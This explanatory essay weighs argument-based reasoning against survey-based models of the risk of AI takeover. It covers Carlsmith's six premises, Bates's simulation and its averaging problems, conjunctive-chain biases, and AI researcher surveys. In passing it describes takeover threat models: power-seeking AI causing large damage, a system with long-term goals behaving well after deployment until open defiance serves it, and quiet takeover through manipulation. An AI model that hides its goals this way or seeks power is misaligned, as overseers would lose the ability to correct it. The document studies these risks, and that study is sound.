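# Should specific arguments move a forecast of AI takeover more than survey-based models of risk?

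## What is the disagreement between arguing from cases and counting opinions?

AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future. The term excludes harm that people deliberately cause with AI. No takeover has happened, so forecasters cannot estimate its probability from past frequencies. One approach is to reason about what companies will build, what goals training will instil, and whether anyone could stop a system that misbehaved. Another is to ask many people for their probabilities and combine the answers. People who study the subject disagree about which approach deserves more weight.

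The disagreement came up in 2022 in a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to use evidence and calculation to guide their giving and careers. Alex Bates, a health economist who posts there as Froolow, had entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) in a prize contest on AI forecasts held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. Bates had asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step on a path to catastrophe, then simulated thousands of combinations of their answers. The headline estimate for the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%.

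A commenter objected to the model's structure, in which catastrophe requires every step to happen. The commenter guessed that the same survey, applied to a model with several separate routes to catastrophe, would give a far higher estimate that deserved no more trust. Bates answered that the structure needed an essay of its own, and that a looser one might even lower the estimated risk of takeover, for instance by raising that of deliberate misuse. The commenter replied that "specific arguments about what's going to happen and why" would be far more persuasive in favor of a low estimate than models built on surveys.

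Bates had partly anticipated this. *Dissolving AI Risk* says its weakest element is the premise that a survey of people who worry about AI can substitute for a reliable distribution of the risk. Bates still thought that the mathematical effect behind the 1.6% would remain if the numbers came from a better source.

### Credences, odds and evidence

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, interpreted as the odds at which they would bet either way. Nick Beckstead supplied the Future Fund's numbers for the contest as credences, and he told entrants that he had not based them on a detailed statistical model.

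Odds make it easier to see how evidence changes a credence. A credence of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or 3 to 17. Suppose the forecaster learns something that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. That ratio is the Bayes factor of the evidence, and it multiplies the odds. The odds become 9 to 17, which is a probability of 9/26, or about 35%. Further evidence with a Bayes factor of one third would return the credence to 15%.

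This calculation applies to both arguments and opinions. A good argument for takeover is evidence to the extent that one would be more likely to find such an argument in a world heading for takeover than in one that is not. The fact that 42 people gave certain numbers also has a Bayes factor, and its size depends on what those people know that the forecaster has not already taken into account. Someone who prefers arguments therefore only has to hold that the Bayes factor for opinions is close to 1, not that opinions are worthless.

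An object-level argument is a reason about the subject itself, here what AI systems will do and why. "Companies will catch most dangerous tendencies in testing" is an object-level argument, while "most researchers are not worried" is a reason based on what people believe. Some object-level arguments count against alarm. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, uses them to list holes in the usual case for catastrophe, and it is the kind of thing the commenter was asking for. A survey-based model calculates an overall risk from probabilities collected from many people. A scenario is a concrete, step-by-step account of future events. Writers often use scenarios to convey arguments, but a story about how a takeover could happen is not by itself a reason to think it will.

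Forecasters also distinguish the inside view, which is based on the details of the case, from the outside view, which is based on how similar cases turned out. Surveys are a poor fit for the outside view, because most people who answer a question about takeover are presumably reporting their own inside views, and averaging 42 of those does not produce a record of similar cases.

### Carlsmith's six premises

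Bates took the steps in the survey from a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021, breaks the case for worry into six premises and assigns a credence to each. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans and that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also understand the world well enough to predict how power over humans would affect their plans.

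Each credence in the table assumes that the premises above it hold, and all six refer to the period up to 2070. The last column is the running product.

| Premise, in plain words | Carlsmith's credence (2021) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
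| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises and rounded the result to 5%. The first five give a 5.4% chance of takeover, and the sixth is a judgement about how bad takeover would be. He treated the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. A reader of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version he posted for comment, had pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe by way of six named premises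 is not the same as a 5% chance of catastrophe overall.

He made only modest claims for the figures. With pessimistic and optimistic inputs, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. Bates found no published changes to individual premises that would explain the increase, so readers can recompute the original 5% but not the revised figure.

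The numbers take up a few pages near the end of a long report, and most of the rest is argument about specifics. On the fifth premise, for example, Carlsmith expects that systems which steal money or seize infrastructure would provoke recalls, laws, treaties and perhaps bans on whole classes of system. He notes that nuclear accidents cut the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that societies have largely held off from human cloning. These examples suggest that a trillion dollars of damage would not grow into a full takeover. But he also considers that AI could automate its own development and leave little time to react, that cautious developers could lose ground to careless ones, and that a system with long-term goals may behave well for years after deployment because open defiance would not yet serve those goals. His 40% is an attempt to weigh all this. A reader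 who thinks the historical parallels are weak, or the danger of a patient AI is exaggerated, can tell which number to change and in which direction.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) develops Carlsmith's argument further by matching his premises to narrower claims, such as that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment, and that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones. Researchers can look for evidence on these claims without settling the whole question.

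Carlsmith also encouraged readers who disagreed to put in their own numbers, which made the argument easy to turn into a questionnaire. Rohin Shah did this in the Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, then moved to about 4% after deciding that he had set the fourth premise too low. When Bates searched for models to use, he found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that had put different probabilities into the same structure. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* adapts that structure for its own questionnaire. Bates left out the first premise, since the contest question assumed that advanced AI would arrive, and added a question about whether people would refrain from deliberately giving an AI a catastrophic task. Carlsmith had given the premise about disempowering all of humanity 40%. The 42 respondents averaged 57%, and the 14 who described themselves as at least marginally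 expert averaged 76%.

Both camps can therefore use the same document, but they differ on what to do when people disagree about a premise. If one person gives the third premise 10% and another gives it 80%, a survey-based model combines the two figures. Someone who argues from cases asks both people why, and expects at least one of them to have missed something. The survey records how far apart informed people are, which a single author doesn't know. But it loses the reasons that would show who is mistaken, so a critic of an average of 57% has no line of reasoning to attack.

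Carlsmith's estimates also rely on other people's opinions. His 65% for the first premise drew partly on expert opinion. He also adjusted his numbers for two doubts unrelated to how AI works. He thought that such specific visions of the future generally turn out wrong, and that the people with whom he discussed the subject most were heavily selected for being worried about it.

### What the Future Fund said would change its mind

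The contest's main question was how likely humanity is to go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming AGI arrives by 2070. AGI roughly meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transforms the economy to a comparable degree. Beckstead's answer was 15%, a personal figure that did not necessarily represent his colleagues' views. The fund offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for analysis that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It offered similar prizes for changing its estimates of when AGI will arrive.

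The Bayes factors needed to reach the thresholds are smaller than the sums of money suggest. Going from 15% to 35% takes a factor of about 3, the same as in the worked example above, and going down to 7% takes a factor of about 2.3 against the claim. The thresholds for the larger prizes were not symmetrical, since reaching 3% takes a factor of 5.7 against the claim and reaching 75% takes a factor of 17 in its favor. If Beckstead had adopted Bates's 1.6% outright, the update would have been a factor of about 11 against the claim.

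The 15% is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which accounts for the chance that nobody can build the systems by 2070 and ignores anything that happens later. Dividing the 5% by the 65% he gives his first premise, that the systems can be built by then, yields about 8%, close to the fund's lower threshold. Beckstead found Carlsmith's estimates reasonable, though he thought the final figure was perhaps somewhat low. He wrote that he would probably update if someone convinced him that the premises deserved much higher or lower probabilities.

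He encouraged entrants to rely more on argument than on opinion, but he didn't exclude opinion. He liked deductively valid arguments with carefully investigated premises, such as Carlsmith's, and asked people to avoid appeals to authority. Yet he also thought that a group of relevant technical experts could be pretty persuasive if they reached quite different conclusions and explained them, ideally by pointing out the errors in the best existing arguments. To check the fund's own bias, he arranged for a panel of superforecasters, generalists with unusually high measured accuracy in forecasting tournaments, to review some of the entries and recommend prizes that the fund had wrongly withheld.

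The contest was never completed because the fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy while entries were still open. Beckstead, who had left the fund by then, wrote that the prizes would very probably not be paid. Open Philanthropy later ran its own contest on nearly the same question and judged essays by how much they informed the thinking of a panel of its staff.

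### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The commenter's remark is about what would persuade one reader. Researchers can study what does move forecasters, which is a psychological question, by giving people arguments and recording their credences before and after. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes such a study, with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. Prize contests provide similar evidence, but it is harder to interpret, since a judge who stays at 15% may have read poor essays or may be stubborn.

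How far an argument should move a forecast depends on the evidence it provides, and nobody can determine that by watching whether people change their minds. A reader may go from 5% to 20% after reading a gripping scenario that contains no new information, and an expert may dismiss a sound argument because he dislikes its author. To judge whether an argument deserves a Bayes factor of 3, someone has to examine the argument itself.

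The habits that make forecasts more accurate can differ from what an ideal reasoner should do. Even if a perfect judge of arguments would need no surveys, real forecasters judge arguments imperfectly, and one who always follows the argument that seems best may score worse than one who copies the average of a crowd. Only a record of resolved forecasts can show which method is more accurate, and that record may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Beckstead acknowledged this limit in his own panel of superforecasters. They had demonstrated better track records only on shorter-term events, so he valued them as a calibrated and impartial lay jury.

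Forecasts of AI progress can build up such a record because questions about benchmarks and release dates resolve within months or years, but forecasts of takeover cannot. If a takeover happens, nobody will be able to score the forecasts. If 2070 arrives without one, a forecaster who said 5% and a forecaster who said 35% will both have called it unlikely, and the outcome will favour the first over the second by a Bayes factor of only about 1.5.

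## How does a survey become a risk estimate?

Bates derived the 1.6% estimate from 42 respondents' answers through several calculations. Almost all of the respondents put the overall risk higher, as Bates acknowledged to a commenter, so the low figure has to come from how Bates combined their answers.

### From 42 questionnaires to 5,000 chains

Bates recruited respondents through three online communities that discuss AI risk: the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each respondent gave a single probability for each of six steps. Five were Carlsmith's last five premises, and Bates added the other, that nobody deliberately gives an AI a catastrophic task.

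Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, because neither 0% nor 100% can be converted into usable odds. An answer of 99.9% stayed the same, so it counted as more certain than an answer of 100%.

The simulation then creates artificial respondents. For each one, a spreadsheet randomly and independently picks one person's answer to each of the six questions, then multiplies the six answers together. An artificial respondent can therefore combine the answers of six different people. With 42 people and six questions, about 5.5 billion combinations are possible, of which Bates drew 5,000.

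*'Dissolving' AI Risk* summarises the results with more than one kind of average, including the familiar arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each of n probabilities into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back into a probability. For 1% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 9%.

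| Figure | How Bates obtained it |
|---|---|
| 18.7% | Geometric mean of odds for each question separately, then the product of the six averages; no simulation |
| 9.6% | Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulated products |
| 1.6% | Geometric mean of odds of the same 5,000 products |
| About 51% | Share of the 5,000 products below 3%; a proportion, not an average |

The last figure implies that the median chain has a risk just under 3%. About 5% of the chains have a risk of 50% or more. When Bates used only the 14 self-described experts, the share below 3% fell to between 35% and 40%.

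### A method made for counting civilisations

Bates took the procedure from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper about why nobody has found signs of alien life. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life at each one seems to imply many civilisations, and the Fermi paradox is that we see none. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

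Their toy example multiplies nine factors to get the probability of a civilisation at any one star. Each factor could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a probability of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it holds none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When each factor varied over its range instead, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

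They then did the same with published estimates for each factor, repeatedly drawing one value per factor at random and multiplying them. The resulting distribution for the number of civilisations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, with a 30% probability of a number below one, so an empty galaxy would not be very surprising.

When the factors in the toy example vary, the expected number of civilisations is still 100, but some simulated galaxies are crowded and others are empty. Sandberg and colleagues needed only the probability of an empty galaxy. Contest entrants had to give a single probability of catastrophe, which is already an average over the possibilities. Bates quoted an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander in which God flips a coin to create either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but we should expect to see either 10 billion or none.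 A commenter replied that if God's coin decides between a 3% and a 33% risk of extinction, the risk before anyone sees the coin is 18%.

### How much the simulation contributes

According to Bates, the result is low because high draws cannot make up for low ones. Six steps at 60% each multiply to about 5%. If the fifth draw is 10% instead, the product of the first five is about 1%, and even a sixth draw of 100% cannot raise it.

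This is a fair description of a typical chain, but not of the mean. When quantities vary independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Suppose half the respondents answer 30% to every question and half answer 90%, so the average answer is 60%. Six steps of exactly 60% would give 4.7%. After random mixing, about two thirds of the chains fall below that, and the median chain gives 2%. But one chain in 64 has 90% at every step and reaches 53%, and high chains like that bring the mean back up to exactly 4.7%.

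The same is true of the survey data. At a commenter's request, Bates took the arithmetic mean of the answers to each question and multiplied the six means. The product was 9.74%, and the mean of the simulated chains was 9.65%. Bates attributed the small gap to missing answers, though random sampling could also produce it.

So the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Bates credited to the treatment of uncertainty, comes from two changes in the type of average used. Replacing the geometric mean of odds with the arithmetic mean within each question lowers the estimate from 18.7% to 9.74%. The geometric mean of odds is higher at this stage because answers near 100% become enormous odds (99% is 99 to 1, and 99.9% is 999 to 1). The simulation then moves the mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point, to 9.65%. Replacing the arithmetic mean across the chains with the geometric mean of odds lowers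 it to 1.6%.

Bates tested the procedure by shifting Carlsmith's estimates randomly by no more than 1% and running the simulation. The result was almost the same as the one from Carlsmith's own figures, as it should be when there is little uncertainty. This rules out a spreadsheet error, but it doesn't settle which average to use when the answers are far apart.

### Mixing one person's answers with another's

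The rule about means requires the answers to be independent. A commenter used two imaginary forecasters to show what happens when the answers are correlated. Aida gives 10% at each of six steps, which multiplies to one in a million. Bjorn gives 99% at each, which multiplies to about 94%. Someone who trusts them equally would average the two totals and get 47%. Bates's method would instead pick Aida's or Bjorn's answer at random for each step. Only one chain in 64 would consist entirely of Bjorn's answers, and the mean over all the chains would be 0.545 to the sixth power, or 2.6%.

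The difference comes from the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. For two steps, the mean of the product equals the product of the means plus the covariance. People who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, which makes the covariance positive. Randomly mixing their answers removes it.

Another commenter suggested testing this on the survey by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. Bates did so, and the table shows the results alongside those for Aida and Bjorn.

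| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Aida and Bjorn, each kept whole | 47% | 0.4% |
| Aida and Bjorn, answers mixed | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Survey respondents, each kept whole | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Survey respondents, answers mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Bates concluded that correlated answers might be lowering the result by about half, and considered this tolerable because the respondents disagreed by orders of magnitude. But the effect was large for the contest, where Beckstead's figure was 15%. The survey's mean is above 15% if each respondent's answers are kept together, and well below it if answers from different respondents are mixed.

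Mixing also puts unusual answers into a larger share of the chains. By Bates's count, 10 of the 42 respondents (24%) gave at least one answer below 10%, for a total of 19 such answers, but at least 37% of the possible chains include one of them. The geometric mean is very sensitive to such low answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

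Whether to mix different people's answers depends on why each person's answers are correlated. If Aida gives every step a low probability because she is cheerful by temperament, mixing her answers with other people's may cancel an error. But if she does so because she expects AI to develop slowly, which would make several steps less likely at once, her answers should be kept together. A chain that joins her first answer to Bjorn's second would then describe a future that neither of them expects. The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn favoured something in between, because learning that Bjorn was wrong about the first step would be a reason to trust him less on the other five.

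Bates replied that the correlations in the survey were modest and mostly involved the question about how hard safe systems are to build. Merging closely related steps, which reduced the six steps to four, made very low-risk chains somewhat rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. This is reassuring about the 1.6%, but the arithmetic mean still nearly doubles when each respondent's answers are kept together.

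### Which average is a fair bet?

An employee of the FTX Foundation, which included the Future Fund, argued in a personal capacity that nobody should bet at 1.6%. In the employee's example, coin A is fair, and coin B has a 99% chance of heads if coin A lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails. Coin B's overall chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is about 10%. Bates answered that the essay had averaged odds, not probabilities. In the coin example, the geometric mean of the odds is 1:1, which is a probability of 50%.

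The employee then changed the example. Coin A is fair, coin B has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, and the player wins only if both land heads. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so the correct estimate is the average, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the player should accept the bet because its expected gain is $5, but a player who used the 9% estimate would wrongly refuse.

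Defenders of the geometric mean of odds recommend it for a different purpose, pooling the forecasts of several people who have considered the same question. It reflects the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which barely affects an arithmetic mean. It also handles new evidence consistently, so evidence that triples every forecaster's odds (a Bayes factor of 3) also triples the pooled odds. One defender reported that it had outperformed both the arithmetic mean and the median in two large comparisons, but still advised using the arithmetic mean to combine models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

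The 5,000 chains are hard to describe as forecasts, since nobody holds them. Bates presented them as worlds we might be living in, and the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean for combining the risks of possible worlds. One commenter showed the problem using Bates's chart, in which 7.6% of the worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points, so the total risk must exceed 1.6%. A reader who prefers to treat the respondents as forecasters can pool their answers directly, without a simulation, and gets 2.3%.

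Bates conceded much of this, writing that the preference for the geometric mean was weak and that both averages were only snapshots of a distribution that funders should look at whole. In the comments, Bates gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The owner then learns that the yearly chance is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for all others. The owner's overall estimate may still be 10%, but finding out who did the wiring is now worthwhile, because the answer determines whether to sell the house or cancel an expensive insurance policy.

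That is good advice for a funder, and the FTX Foundation employee said that the fund's own cost-benefit estimates already worked with distributions. It is less clear that the survey supplies the right distribution, because the questionnaire asked for single numbers. A respondent who is sure that survival depends on something like a coin flip in 2040 would write 50%, and so would one who thinks the danger is equally likely to be trivial or nearly impossible to avert. If all 42 respondents had given the same numbers, the simulation would have produced no spread, however uncertain each of them was. The chart of low-risk and high-risk worlds therefore shows how much the respondents disagreed. Bates noted that some of them had told him their beliefs had two peaks, which the form could not record.

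### Does a long chain push the answer down?

Every figure so far assumes that catastrophe requires all six steps. Critics have argued that models of this kind, called conjunctive models, give estimates that are too low even when the arithmetic is correct.

Their standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his chance of nomination was at most 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two implied a 25% chance of nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy* acknowledges that a low figure may have been reasonable at the outset. The more likely error was in the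 numbers for the last two stages, because a Trump who had already passed the first four would be a far stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind.

Each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, lists failure to do this as the first cause of the problem. He adds that even people who know the rule find it hard to update far enough on an event they are only imagining. For example, if a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one third, because the first blue bean shows that the rest are blue. Multiplying one third by itself 100 times, as if the draws were independent, gives a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point.

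People may also avoid extreme answers. If the right probability were 95% at each of six steps, the product would be 74%. If respondents gave a more modest 80% at each step, it would be 26%. The commenter who had asked Bates for specific arguments thought that a survey makes both errors more likely, since some respondents will stay near 50% for fear of seeming overconfident and others will forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened.

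A chain can also include steps that catastrophe doesn't need. One commenter argued that two of Carlsmith's premises are unnecessary. Even if incentives were weak, people could still build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, and even if safe systems were easy to build, somebody might try a strange design just to see what happened. Removing those two premises and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers the same raises his estimate from 5% to 16%.

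Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reversed the structure by treating catastrophe as the default and listing things that would all have to go right for humanity to avoid it. This makes catastrophe the disjunctive outcome, because any single failure is enough to cause it. If there are six requirements and each has an 80% chance of being met, humanity has about a 26% chance of surviving.

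Bates replied that a model should multiply probabilities when an outcome requires several things together (the "conjunctive" case) and add them when there are several routes to it (the "disjunctive" case). Bates also said that critics who thought Carlsmith's structure was wrong should publish a better one with numbers, which Soares had not done. This was a reasonable request, but the absence of a rival model is weak evidence for Carlsmith's, because people who think there are many routes to disaster may be less inclined to write their views as a list of probabilities to multiply.

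Disjunctive models have their own bias, which is that they can overstate risk. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses this problem. Six independent routes to disaster at 10% each give a 47% chance that at least one succeeds. If the right figure for each is 5%, the total is only 26%. An author who thinks of six more routes at 10% gets 72%, but the real total will be lower if the routes overlap or if one safeguard would block several of them. People may also fail to multiply probabilities when they should, an error that *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses. Ten independent steps at 90% each all succeed only 35% of the time, which is less than many people would guess.

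### Changing the structure

Carlsmith's chain leaves out timing, so it cannot represent the possibility that researchers learn to make AI safe before a dangerous system takes over. In an entry for Open Philanthropy's later contest, Bates rebuilt the chain as a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a catastrophe of some other kind, and a complete solution to the safety problem. Bates fixed the probability of each step at the mean of the survey answers and varied only the dates from one simulation to the next. Adding the race reduced the estimated risk from out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

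The starting point of 9.8% comes from the same survey as the 1.6% but is six times as high because Bates used arithmetic means this time. The reduction comes from disagreement about dates. The median respondent expected catastrophe in the mid-2050s and a solution in 2060, slightly too late, but about a fifth of the responses put the solution first. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Some of the reduction is not reassuring, because it comes from simulations in which a different disaster happened first.

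Bates acknowledged that the new model was cruder than Carlsmith's in some respects. It treats safety as a problem that researchers solve all at once, after which the risk falls to zero. In a rough trial, Bates also included a partial success, in which a test could identify unsafe systems before anyone gave them dangerous responsibilities. This reduced the estimated risk considerably further. Bates's revision lowered the original estimate by adding a route to safety that Carlsmith's chain had left out, although critics of the original essay had expected a better structure to raise it.

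Researchers on the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the reviewers who assessed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, and they can replace each number with a range. With Carlsmith's own estimates, widening the ranges lowers the median result from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean. The researchers concluded that the apparent gain in safety was an illusion. They pointed out that in a model like Soares's, greater uncertainty would create the opposite illusion by making catastrophe appear more likely.

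Their model also combines the chain with outside-view considerations. Some of these support lower estimates, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe and the tendency to exaggerate the effects of new technologies. Another supports a higher estimate, since humans displaced other species by being more intelligent, and more intelligent machines might displace humans. The user estimates the risk from these considerations and chooses how much weight to give that estimate relative to the chain's. If the chain gave 10% and the outside considerations gave 2%, the weighted average would be 8% if the chain counted three times as much, and 6% if they counted equally. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the outside considerations more influence than the default setting did. The researchers also wanted to include a chain in which survival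 requires several successes, and to account for uncertainty about which of the two structures is right, but the published version has only Carlsmith's chain.

The workshop participants had trouble with the premise that power-seeking systems would first cause a trillion dollars of damage. Some of the takeovers they considered would happen quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, or through an AI acquiring resources legally. A respondent who thinks a quiet takeover is the most likely kind would have to give that premise a low probability, so multiplying the premises' probabilities would produce a low risk estimate even if the respondent was worried about takeover.

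## What do surveys about AI risk measure?

Bates combined probabilities that people had typed into a form. A respondent who types 5% may have thought about the question for years, or may have seen something at work that outsiders don't know. Another with the same answer may be repeating what colleagues say, or giving the first number that seemed reasonable. A forecaster should give their answers different weight, but they look identical in the data.

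### Who answered in 2023

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They looked for everyone who had published at six venues in 2022 and wrote to 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of the working addresses.

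This is a much broader sample than Bates's 42 respondents, who came from communities that discuss AI risk. But most of the people invited didn't respond, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives several reasons to think this made little difference. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded less often than average and gave higher probabilities of disaster, so their absence would have lowered the result. The most convincing evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample,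 so that figure can't be due to people who were already committed to worrying about AI.

The same comparison suggests that many respondents had given the number little thought. AI Impacts gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example of the answer "very little." Only about 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. The 5% comes mostly from people who know how AI systems work, but few of them have studied this subject, and they gave their answers in a 15-minute questionnaire.

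Giving extinction a 5% chance doesn't necessarily mean that a researcher is alarmed. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher could consistently hold both views, for instance if they think the public worries about the wrong dangers.

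### How the wording changes the answer

Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Share giving at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
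| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |
| Advanced AI, assuming someone builds it, has extremely bad effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |

The second question is the closest to AI takeover, because the first also covers people who deliberately use AI to cause a disaster. Any disaster caused by a failure to control AI also counts under the first question, so the second can't consistently be given a higher probability. Yet its median was twice as high. This exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. The share who did so was 47% on the first question and 51% on the second, a gap small enough to be chance.

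The means are harder to reconcile. The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was only 9%, even though that question assumes that someone builds advanced AI, which should raise the probability. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have left less for the worst one. A journalist could truthfully report 5%, 9%, 10% or 16% from this survey. None of these figures is strictly a probability of extinction, because three of the questions include permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know which disasters respondents had in mind.

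Wording had a far larger effect on questions about timing. Respondents together gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

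In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest some possible reasons for the 69-year difference. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed several about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and may have made people think of physical work, or of when employers would adopt the machines. None of these reasons obviously justifies such a large difference. The difference matters for estimates of takeover because the first premise in Carlsmith's argument concerns what people can build by 2070. A forecaster who relied on the question about tasks would think full automation more likely than not by then, while one who relied on the question about occupations would think it unlikely.

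The format of the question changed the forecasts even for a single milestone. Some respondents gave the probability that machines could do every task by certain years, and their answers reached 50% at 34 years away. Others gave the years in which the probability would reach certain levels, and their answers reached 50% at 17 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both formats equal weight.

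Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, and his colleagues found an even larger effect among college graduates in 2023. Some of the graduates first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant something tiny when they wrote 5%. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, but many respondents wrote 10% or 50%. This is a good reply to the idea that respondents misreported their beliefs, but it doesn't show that they had a definite belief before they saw the question.

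Some surveys ask for answers in words instead of numbers. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving AI system could be a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% called this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. These shares can't be converted into a probability, because one person may call a 2% risk plausible while another reserves the word for a 40% risk.

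Some survey questions measure what respondents expect the group to think instead of what they think themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. An expert who is certain that progress will be slower might still answer 23% because she expects that share of the panel to disagree.

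### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Czech site Smartmania (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*), 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, giving a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18%. About a tenth of the people contacted took part, a smaller share than in 2023.

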